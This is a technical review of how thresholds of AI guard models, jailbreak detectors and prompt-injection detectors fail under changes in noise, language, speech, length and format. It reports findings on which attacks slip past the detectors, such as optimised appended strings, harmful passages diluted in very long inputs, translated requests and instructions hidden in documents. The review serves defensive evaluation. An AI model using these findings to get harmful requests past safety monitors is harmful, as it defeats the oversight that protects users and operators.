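Even a high AUROC is only a rough guide to how many attacks a detector will catch at a given threshold, because real scores need not follow bell curves. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. On attacks that add an optimised string of characters to the request, one detector had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 11% of attacks at an FPR of 5.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Two bell curves of equal width with that AUROC would give about 73% detection at the lower FPR. The attack scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold, so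 lowering it slightly was enough to catch them all. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure, as opposed to a ranking failure, where the detector fails to score attacks above benign prompts.

### Why temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox, and credits *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) with promoting it for neural networks. With two labels, a guard model's score depends only on the difference between its logits. Temperature scaling divides every difference by the same positive number, the temperature, so it cannot change which of two inputs scores higher. If a degraded benign input has a difference of 2.5 and a clean harmful one has 2.4, a temperature of 2 turns these into 1.25 and 1.2, and the benign input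 still scores higher.

The same is true of the worked example. Halving every raw score also halves the means, the spreads and the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on clean inputs, so degraded inputs still have a 6.3% FPR and 45% detection. A separate temperature for each band could change how clean and degraded inputs rank against each other, but not how degraded inputs rank among themselves, so detection at a 1% FPR in the degraded band would still be 18%.

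With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change the order of inputs. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes, in which the top label has a probability of 0.45 for image A and 0.40 for image B. At a temperature of 0.3, these become 0.59 and 0.77, which reverses the order. Image A has a close runner-up at 0.40, while B's other labels are all at 0.20, so sharpening the probabilities raises B's top probability more. The order of the labels within one input never changes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always keeps the predicted label. Because the order of inputs can change, a guard model with a middle label such as "controversial" could flag a slightly different set of inputs after temperature scaling, even with a recalibrated threshold. But the temperature contains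 no information about an individual input's quality, so there is no reason to expect the new order to correct for differences in quality.

### The prevalence correction

Another standard correction adjusts probabilities when the share of harmful inputs changes. It works with odds, which are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input is harmful equal the odds before anyone looks at it, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the input. If only the prevalence changes, from π to π′, the evidence stays the same and

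new log-odds = old log-odds + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π))

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker) gives an equivalent formula for any number of classes. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set where one input in eleven is harmful, and an operator deploys it where one in 10,000 is. The correction subtracts 6.91 from the log-odds of every score. This lowers a score of 0.95 from log-odds of 2.94 to −3.96, which is a probability of 1.9%.

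The formula requires the distribution of inputs within each class to stay the same. Flores, Smith and colleagues make this assumption for medical tests in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), and note that the original scores must also be meaningful probabilities. A change in input quality breaks the assumption because it changes what benign and harmful inputs look like to the classifier.

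Applying the correction anyway would not help, because adding the same constant to every input's log-odds has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold. For the degraded inputs in the worked example, the choice would still be between 18% detection at a 1% FPR and 75% detection at a 23% FPR.

It can also do damage if the operator mistakes a fall in quality for a rise in harm. When the new prevalence is unknown, one standard method that Saerens and colleagues describe estimates it from the share of inputs flagged, using error rates measured earlier:

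estimated prevalence = (share flagged − *F*) / (*D* − *F*)

The method is inaccurate even when its assumption holds. In a simulation where the true share of one class was 10%, its estimates averaged 18.1%, while the iterative method from Saerens and colleagues averaged 14.7%.

Suppose 40% of traffic is degraded, as in the worked example, and the true prevalence is one in 10,000. The classifier flags 3.14% of inputs, nearly all of them benign. With the clean error rates, the estimated prevalence is (3.14% − 1%) / (75% − 1%), or 2.9%, which is 290 times the true figure. The correction would then make the estimated odds of harm for every input about 300 times higher than they would be with the correct prevalence. In a system that flags inputs above a fixed probability, the extra false alarms would therefore lead to even more false alarms.

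## Failures on noisy text, other languages, speech and images

The most detailed measurements of a fixed threshold on noisy text come from models that classify what a user wants, not whether a request is harmful. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Li (2026) tested two "decision models", which receive a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The models were Jev, a commercial model available only through an API, and Laya, which has public weights. The texts were short voice-assistant commands from MASSIVE, a dataset that covers 52 language varieties, or locales. For each command, the model had to pick the user's intent, such as asking about the weather, from five options.

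The error rates of these models therefore can't be used to estimate those of a guard model. The experiments are relevant here because the system uses a threshold. It acts on the top option automatically if that option's probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise sends the command to a person.

### Typing errors and a 95% promise

Brom and Li took 2,000 commands in Portuguese and the same 2,000 in English. They used half of each set to choose a threshold meant to guarantee that at least 95% of automatic decisions would be correct, and the other half to test it. They added noise only to the test half: typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of words, swapped neighbouring words, lower case without punctuation, missing accents, and a mixture of all of these.

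A threshold depends on which examples are in the calibration set, so it was chosen again on each of 1,000 random draws of clean commands. A draw's threshold misses the promised accuracy if fewer than 95% of automatic decisions are correct. The table shows the results for the mixture with typos in 10% of words.

| Model and language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, noisy |
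|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned Laya, English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Original Laya, Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Original Laya, English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

The last column shows how often accuracy fell below 95%, not how far. On clean text, the fine-tuned Laya made so few mistakes that a threshold could accept nearly every command and still keep accuracy at 95% or above. On noisy text, Laya made more mistakes, and the same threshold accepted those too. Accuracy then fell below 95% almost every time, though probably by only about one percentage point.

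Jev lost about the same accuracy in both languages, but its guarantee failed five times as often in English. The likely reason is that Jev was barely 95% accurate on clean Portuguese text, so calibration set a stricter threshold for Portuguese. That threshold sent about 25 commands in 1,000 to a person, compared with about six in English, and it would also have stopped some of the mistakes that noise caused. If this explanation is right, Jev's better performance on clean English text made its English threshold more fragile.

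Typos caused most of the performance loss, while swapping words or dropping punctuation changed almost nothing. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), a test of 41 models on 500 MASSIVE commands, found a similar pattern. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, removing punctuation lowered accuracy by 0.24 percentage points on average. Converting text to lower case had no effect, but this result is less informative because MASSIVE's commands are already in lower case. Typos did lower accuracy, and a model's accuracy on clean text did not predict by how much. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy but lost almost nine times as much as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

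Typos matter partly because language models read text as tokens. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rare strings into several pieces. A single wrong letter can therefore replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on realistic changes to text, such as Turkish typed on an English keyboard. Noise hurt the models more in other languages than in English, and a model that reads individual bytes was among the most robust.

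Removing punctuation can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy if the classifier has learned to rely on it. Brom and Li also fine-tuned Laya to distinguish fake from real Portuguese news. Typos lowered this version's accuracy by only 0.5 points, but removing punctuation lowered it by 34.3 points. Fake articles in the data had more exclamation marks and quotation marks, and a simple statistical model that used only such surface features, and no words, reached 80.7% accuracy. A safety classifier could learn a similar shortcut if, for example, the harmful examples in its training data were typed more carelessly than the benign ones.

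### What training with noise recovered

In another experiment, Brom and Li added random noise to half of the commands on which they fine-tuned Laya. Accuracy on noisy Portuguese text rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text, so the training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. Accuracy on noisy English text rose by 0.8 points. Accuracy on clean text did not fall in either language.

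But 94.6% is below the promised 95%, so a threshold that lets nearly everything through would still fail. Training with noise can also reduce accuracy on ordinary text. When the team retrained the fake-news classifier on text without punctuation or capitals, its accuracy on such text rose from 60.6% to 93.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary articles fell by about seven points.

### Guard models on misspelt text

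Direct tests of safety classifiers on misspelt text rarely report the two error rates separately. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), in *PL-Guard*, tested guard models on 900 Polish texts, 200 of them safe. They then added 1 to 20 errors to each text, including typing slips, altered accents and mistakes typical of text recognition in scans. They scored the models by macro F1. F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number, and macro F1 averages the F1 for finding unsafe texts with the F1 for finding safe ones.

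| Classifier | Macro F1, clean | Macro F1, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted without examples | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| HerBERT, fine-tuned on Polish safety data | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted without examples | 0.69 | 0.70 |

HerBERT, a small Polish language model, held up best. It is unclear from the scores whether the other models missed more harmful texts or flagged more safe ones. On this test set, a guard could get a macro F1 of 0.60 by missing half of the harmful texts and never flagging a safe one, or by catching every harmful text but flagging 82% of the safe ones. An operator would have to lower the threshold in the first case and raise it in the second.

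In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested moderation systems on Singlish, a Singaporean mix of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They made five copies of each text with random misspellings and changes to capitals and punctuation, and kept the threshold at 0.5. The F1 score of OpenAI's moderation system fell from 64.0 to 52.2 (out of 100), while that of LionGuard 2, which the team had trained mostly on local comments, fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. The score of its predecessor, LionGuard 1, rose from 58.4 to 64.2. A plausible explanation for the rise is that the noise pushed LionGuard 1's outputs above a threshold that had been too high for Singlish, since noise is unlikely to have made harm easier to recognise. However, Tan and colleagues do not report the outputs needed to check this.

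Random errors of this kind may exaggerate the problem. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a typo generator that follows each language's keyboard layout. They found that language models handled its errors better than random ones, possibly because similar real typos appear in training data. The performance of the 18 models they tested also fell less on judging whether one sentence follows from another than on mathematical reasoning. Another weakness of the Polish test material is that most of the texts are chatbot answers, which seldom contain typing errors.

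Real misspellings can still reduce accuracy. According to *CRYPTEXT* (2023), the accuracy of Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, dropped by nearly 10% when a quarter of the text used spelling variants collected from human writing. Such a collection can mix accidental misspellings with deliberate ones, which Sperduti and Moreo (2025) distinguish in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, so the drop is not a clean measure of the effect of accidental noise.

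The most reassuring result comes from *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), which tested 19 guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take. Only the user's request was reworded, and one version had typos in 8% of the eligible words. The baseline was the share of verdicts that changed after a trivial edit to the spacing. Across the typos and five other English rewordings, no general-purpose guard's rate of changed verdicts was more than 1.4 percentage points above that baseline. However, the rest of each input stayed clean, so the guards could often infer the task without the misspelt words.

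### A threshold set in English

Brom and Li also tested whether a threshold chosen in English would still meet its 95% guarantee in the other 51 locales. They replaced each command with its translation and left the options unchanged. Jev's accuracy fell by 0.3 to 9.4 points, with some of the largest losses in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh. The guarantee held in only 8 of the locales. In the other 43, it failed in 31% to 100% of the calibration draws.

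Yet Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in every locale, compared with 0.016 in English, so its stated confidence remained close to its actual accuracy even where the promise failed. To see how this can happen, suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the model gives every command a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.71, and that both figures exactly match its accuracy.

| Language | Commands at 0.99 | Commands at 0.71 | Correct among automatic decisions |
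|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 100 | 96.2% |
| Second language | 800 | 200 | 93.4% |

The ECE is zero in both languages, so the model's confidence is accurate. But the second language has twice as many doubtful commands, and all of them pass the threshold, which is too low for the new mix of commands. Raising it to 0.8 would increase accuracy to 99% but send 200 commands to a person.

Jev's real figures fit this account. In English it decided more than 99% of commands automatically and got 96.2% of them right, 1.2 points above the promised accuracy. Every locale met the promised accuracy if its own accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less, and missed it if the fall was 1.2 points or more. An ECE of 0.03 is also larger than the 1.2-point margin, so even a small calibration error could push accuracy below the promised level.

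Other models also become overconfident outside English. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 decision models on matched questions in English and 13 other languages. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. Thresholds that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil. Confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers less well, with its AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.853 in Tamil. To keep accuracy at 95%, the models could answer only 60% of questions automatically in Tamil, compared with 85% in English.

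The losses depended heavily on the underlying model. In Tamil, all eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 models lost 2.9 to 5.7. In German, Spanish and Malay, the two groups' losses hardly differed, so a test in a few widely spoken languages would not have exposed the weakness.

### Guard models in other languages

Du and colleagues included content safety among their tasks, and accuracy on it fell by 4.3 points on average while confidence fell by 1.3. On one toxicity benchmark with human translations, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. These figures are rough because they used at most 100 items per benchmark and language. Accuracy also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

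Demirkiran and Ernstberger do report both directions. Their benchmark has 868 safe and 352 unsafe agent actions from 58 user requests. They translated only the requests, into five languages, and left the actions, the agent's notes and the labels unchanged, which makes this a paired test of the request's language. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points. The number after most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters (the values it learns in training).

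| Guard | FPR, German | FPR, Amharic | Detection, German | Detection, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | +4.7 | +5.0 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | +0.3 | +2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | −0.7 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −7.4 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | +3.6 | +1.8 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | −7.6 | −3.8 | −0.9 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With Amharic requests, the largest model in the table blocked about 43 more safe actions, while Nemotron Nano missed about 26 more unsafe ones. Across all 19 guards, every statistically significant loss of detection occurred in a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Models with 12 billion or more mostly erred by blocking too much. The same translation could therefore require a higher threshold on one guard and a lower one on another.

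Some individual users would see much larger changes than these averages suggest. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of associated actions that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable because its decisions did not depend on the request, which was the part Demirkiran and Ernstberger had translated. It gave the same verdicts when they withheld the request altogether.

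The test results may not apply to conversations held entirely in Turkish or Amharic. The extra changes in verdict occurred on actions where the agent's notes repeated the request in English, which suggests that some guards reacted to the mismatch between the two languages.

Another problem is that a language model also produced the translations for this test. Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions on two benchmarks unrelated to safety. Their models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. For instance, accuracy on a reading test was 94.1% with human translations, 97.7% with machine translations and 98.8% in English. A guard model could likewise score better on a translated test than on text written by native speakers.

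Claims about how many languages a guard model covers are open to the same doubt. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that PolyGuard reports coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard of 119, and that their multilingual data depend substantially on machine translation of English safety data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tests a guard outside English on PolyGuard's benchmark of roughly 29,000 prompt-answer pairs, but that benchmark was also translated from English. Tan and colleagues found that adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil comments to their training data lowered their classifier's F1, and they suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity.

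Tan and colleagues found that commercial systems using a threshold of 0.5 can fail badly in one language. OpenAI's moderation system scored an F1 of 64.0 on Singlish and 69.7 on Malay, but 7.4 on Tamil. An F1 of 7.4 means that the system either missed more than 90% of harmful texts or raised at least 16 false alarms for every correct flag. The first seems likelier. Google's Model Armor scored 73.4 on the same Tamil texts, higher than its 62.5 on Singlish, so Tamil isn't too hard for an automated system.

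Guard models show a similar gap between English and African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that every family of guard models it tested scored highest in English, and it calls English results a "deceptive ceiling" for languages with little training data.

Some models, however, are less safe in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) evaluated 61 model configurations in 10 languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable to harmful requests in English than in low-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English, and that the gap depended on the type of harm. Both papers evaluated the main models' responses rather than a separate classifier's scores, so they do not show how a threshold would perform. They suggest that an operator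 should measure each language instead of assuming that rarer ones are worse.

### Dialects and mixed languages

Dialect can raise the false positive rate even within English. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of the safety filters on image generators, cites studies from 2017 and 2019 in which moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also describes disproportionate flagging of such text, even when it does not mention race. These findings mostly concern older toxicity detectors. It is unclear whether current guard models have the same fault at their production thresholds, because the companies that run them do not publish false positive rates by dialect.

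*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) compares safety classifiers across six varieties of Arabic and seven categories of harm, and finds substantial gaps, particularly for the Maghrebi varieties of north-west Africa. Some combinations of dialect and harm contain only safe examples, so they can be used to measure false positives but not missed harm. It omits major varieties such as Gulf and Sudanese Arabic.

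Prompts that switch between languages pose a related difficulty, and the near-random probes described earlier failed on them. Results for Singlish are more hopeful. Using the same classifier design, Tan and colleagues got an average F1 of 80.3 when they trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when they trained only on public English datasets. The lower score was due to the training data, and adjusting the threshold would probably have recovered only part of the difference.

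### Speech

Many voice systems convert speech to text and then run a text classifier on the transcript. Transcription quality is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured this rate for two sizes of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on unsafe turns in conversations spoken by synthetic voices. In some categories of harm, the smaller version made nearly three times as many errors as the larger one. The synthetic voices caused few errors in safe conversations, which suggests that the vocabulary of some harmful topics is hard to transcribe.

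If that holds for real speech, a recogniser could have an acceptable average word error rate and still garble the few words that matter most for safety classification. Switching to a smaller recogniser to save money could then also lower the detection rate, even if the classifier and its threshold stayed the same.

*AudioGuard* (2026) describes a text guard trained on data that include simulated transcription errors and missing punctuation, because transcripts differ from clean text. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) presents a classifier that works directly on speech, and lists accents, background noise and compression as future work.

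No published study appears to report a guard's false positive and detection rates for both typed requests and transcripts of the same requests spoken aloud. None seems to break these rates down by accent or background noise level, either. Transcription errors could plausibly raise or lower the guard's scores.

### Images

There is even less evidence on image guards. *UnsafeBench* (2024) altered samples of 500 images that a classifier had labelled correctly and checked whether the labels changed. Classifiers built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, were the most robust. NudeNet, a smaller classifier trained from scratch on 160,000 images, was the least robust. Three of the four alterations were deliberate attacks and only one was random noise, so the ranking may not apply to accidental damage.

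Blur and compression are more typical of what happens to a photograph as people take, save and forward it. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) used both, along with random noise, to study the confidence that vision-language models state in their answers, but it did not test safety classification. There appears to be no public test that compares an image guard's two error rates on the same pictures before and after ordinary blurring, compression or loss of resolution. As the breast-screening results showed, a stable AUROC would not rule out a problem.

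## Failures when traffic changes in source, length or format

Misspelling or translating a request changes its form but mostly keeps its meaning. Other changes in traffic often alter the content too. For example, when a classifier moves from benchmark prompts to real users, it receives messier writing and different questions, and either may change its error rates.

### From curated prompts to real users

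Tehabsim and colleagues tested five jailbreak detectors, each with four language models. Four of the detectors use the model's internal signals, and the fifth uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For each of the 20 combinations, they set a threshold for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of curated instructions, and then applied it to real prompts from two collections of chatbot traffic, ToxicChat and WildChat.

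One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the 5% target for the false positive rate (FPR). A threshold based on only 200 prompts can miss its target by chance, but chance would rarely push the FPR above about 9%, and most combinations were above that. MTK also had a lower FPR when calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

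Part of the reason is that MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with 1,600 stored examples, and 300 of the benign ones come from Dolly. New Dolly prompts therefore got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. But the perplexity detector stores no examples, and it still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts. Perplexity doesn't measure harm, so this suggests that real prompts differ in form from curated ones, although unusual topics can also raise perplexity.

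Recalibrating on real prompts brought the FPR back to around 5%, but detection also fell, because much of it had depended on a threshold that was too low. The table gives the results for a simple probe, with detection averaged over twelve types of jailbreak.

| Language model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
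| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

At a 1% target, the simple probe on Llama 3 did best of the four internal-signal detectors, catching 41.6% of attacks on average. MTK had a higher AUROC on the same model (0.962) but caught only 17.4%.

MTK, running on Llama 2, was also the detector in the earlier example, where slightly lowering the threshold raised detection of attacks with an optimised string of characters from 11% to 100%. On the 500 benign prompts the team used to measure the FPR, the lower threshold caused only 11 more false alarms. The attack prompts all contained the same underlying request, which could explain why their scores were so close together. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore attached such strings to 850 different requests, and MTK still caught only 11.2% of them, compared with 93.5% without the strings.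 The requests were the same in both cases, so the strings must have caused the misses.

MTK's detection also depends on its stored examples. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts that resembled the string attack, then recalibrating, raised detection of that attack from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven types from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the string attack and cut the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator who adds examples of a newly discovered attack would therefore need to retest the old ones.

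### When the change is mainly in content

A threshold calibrated on one set of benign prompts can flag too many prompts in another, even if they are well written. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) calibrated probes for a 5% false positive rate on one benign set, but the probes flagged 27% to 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Recalibrating on those prompts restored the 5% rate for every method, but detection at that rate ranged from 6.2% to 86.0%.

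A change of task can also shift the threshold a detector needs without making its ranking of inputs much worse. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It monitors how often the model accepts words proposed by a separate drafting model, because triggered inputs lower that rate. The acceptance rate is normally high for structured tasks and lower for summarising, where many continuations are reasonable, so a threshold set on one kind of task may fail on another. Even on news summaries, the hardest case, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.874.

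*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports missed attacks and false positives in different prompt-injection detectors. One caught only 43.5% of attacks written as code, though it caught nearly all attacks elsewhere. Another flagged 25.2% of benign legal text, with no loss of detection. A third had an F1 above 0.98 on the usual test but flagged about a third of benign security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold brought that share below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or above.

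Shire and Kim also trained the detectors five times with different random seeds. For one detector, the threshold with the best F1 on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across seeds. They found that the false alarms came mainly from prompts structured like an injection, and that the collection a prompt came from had a smaller, separate effect. Training on benign prompts that resembled attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts the team had constructed, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained.

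### From human posts to machine text

IBM had a similar experience with a self-harm detector, described in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025). The developers trained it on posts from two Reddit forums, one about suicide and one for teenagers, then tested it on prompts and answers from language models on internal platforms.

| Test data | FPR | FNR | Precision |
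|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 1.8% | 4.0% | 98.1% |
| Questions to a model | 0.6% | 87.5% | 2.6% |
| Answers from a model | 1.2% | 37.5% | 12.7% |
| Logs of prompts and answers | 0.4% | 64.0% | 30.2% |

Precision collapsed because self-harm was rare. Zhang and Ren blame a high level of false refusal for making such detectors almost unusable, but the FPR fell. Their figures imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log entries were harmful, compared with about half of the Reddit posts. With its original error rates, the detector would have had a precision of about 20% on the logs, lower than the 30% it achieved. The change in prevalence alone cannot explain the rise in misses, because it would not affect the FNR. The figures for the questions are rough because they imply that only eight questions were harmful.

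To test whether machine-written text caused the misses, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. The FNR rose from 4.0% to 30.2%, while the FPR hardly changed, from 1.8% to 1.9%. The topics and labels were the same, so the increase in misses looks like an effect of form. But the paraphrases sometimes lost meaning, and some of the increase may come from lost evidence. One published example dropped more than half of a post, including the writer's statement that they felt alone. The FNR was even higher on the logs, probably because of new content as well as machine phrasing.

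Retraining helped far more than a new threshold could have. The team added a third class to the two kinds of Reddit post in the training data, made up of benign log entries that the detector had wrongly flagged. The FNR on the logs fell to 6.7%, the FPR fell to 0.09%, and precision rose to 82%. The new training examples came from the same logs as the test data, so the detector might do worse on a different platform.

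### Very long inputs

The clearest measurements of the effect of length come from tests of the Gemini probes for cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using only short inputs, then tested whether those thresholds still worked on very long ones. They made the long inputs by putting short requests before, after or between large amounts of computer code. The benign versions averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

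| Probe | FPR, short | FPR, long | FNR, short | FNR, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Maximum over rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The averaging probes fail because benign tokens dilute the signal from harmful ones. Suppose each token of a harmful request contributes 4 to the average, each benign token contributes −4, and the threshold is 0. A 50-token harmful request on its own averages 4. With 50 benign tokens added, the average drops to 0. In an input of 900,000 tokens, it is −3.9996, almost the same as the −4 for an input with no harmful request.

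An attention-weighted probe can reduce dilution by learning to give some tokens more weight. But in this example, each of the 50 harmful tokens would need about 18,000 times the weight of an ordinary token for them to make up half of the total weight. Training on short inputs does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights, because a much smaller difference is enough there.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, since benign tokens cannot lower the highest score, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If every benign token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the FPR would be 0.05% for a 500-token input and 59% for a 900,000-token input. Real tokens are not independent, and the probe in the table adds up the maxima from 20 sets of learned weights, called heads. Even so, the same accumulation can explain how its FPR rose from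 1.1% to 82.1%.

The rolling-window probe combines the two methods by computing an attention-weighted average within each run of ten neighbouring tokens, then taking the highest average. With equal weights, one stray token that scores 8 among nine that score −4 produces an average of −2.8, which stays below the threshold. Ten consecutive harmful tokens that each score 4 still average 4, however long the input is. False alarms can still accumulate across windows, but much more slowly. The probe flagged 10 of the 812 long benign inputs.

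Training on long inputs also works. An attention-weighted probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long benign inputs. However, training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The rolling-window design came close to these error rates when trained only on short examples.

The added code makes the input longer without changing what the user is asking for. The comparison isn't fully paired, because the long benign inputs reuse requests from the short test, while the long attacks use harmful requests from a separate set.

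Guard models have the same weakness at much shorter lengths. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) embedded short labelled passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard configurations on inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Detection fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe inputs that the guards passed rose by 1.3 percentage points. WildGuard's detection rate for harmful passages fell from 86% to 0.1%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard held up best, falling from 84% to 69%.

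The false positive rate fell as inputs got longer in 11 of the 15 configurations. For example, Qwen3Guard's streaming model, on its stricter setting, flagged 21.5% of safe inputs at 256 words and 4.8% at 32,768 words, but its detection rate fell from 85% to 18%. Some other guards produced replies that the test could not parse as a verdict, which contributed to both their false positives and their false negatives.

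To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues filled other inputs entirely with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell by 18 points between the shortest and longest of these inputs, compared with 51 points when the filler was neutral. They also gave six of the guards only the harmful passage from a longer input, which raised detection from 47.8% to 70.2%. Giving them the same amount of random filler instead lowered detection to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only if the harmful passage was kept.

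Dilution can also make a classifier worse at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones, which changing the threshold cannot fix. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, studied a guard that compares a language model's internal state at the end of a prompt with its states on 100 short examples. Averaged over two language models, the guard's AUROC for harmful content was 0.742 on inputs of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 on those over 1,000. Using longer examples for long inputs raised the long-input AUROC to 0.722. Reading the internal state every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828.

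Cutting an input short does not always worsen a classifier's results. Another part of the same guard reads only the first 256 tokens, but it still ranked long harmful prompts well because the harmful material in that dataset ran through the whole text. It did poorly in a test of whether answers agreed with a source document. The question and answer came after the document, so it read neither in any input over 1,000 tokens. The limit did not cause the poor results, however, because they were also close to random guessing on short inputs that it read in full. An input's length alone is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence a classifier will lose.

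### Instructions inside documents

Prompt-injection detectors often have to find an instruction in an email, table or web page rather than in a typed prompt. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested how well a threshold works after this change of format. Biswas set a threshold for each of three published detectors at the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 benign typed prompts, which gives a 1% FPR on that set. Biswas then applied the same thresholds to other inputs, including emails and tables with an instruction added at the end.

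| Detector | Missed, typed attacks | Missed, harmful text in documents | Missed, task overrides in documents | Benign documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 65.0% | 69.3% | 39.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 53.2% | 21.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 83.7% | 90.0% | 96.7% | 2.7% |

A task override changes what the model does with the document, for example by making it reply in another language, and need not contain anything harmful. Across all the tests, the FNR ranged from 0.01 to 0.97. It was lowest for typed jailbreak prompts, which the developers had trained the detectors to catch. At these thresholds, the detectors already missed more than half of the typed injection attacks, so the move to documents did not cause all of the misses in the table.

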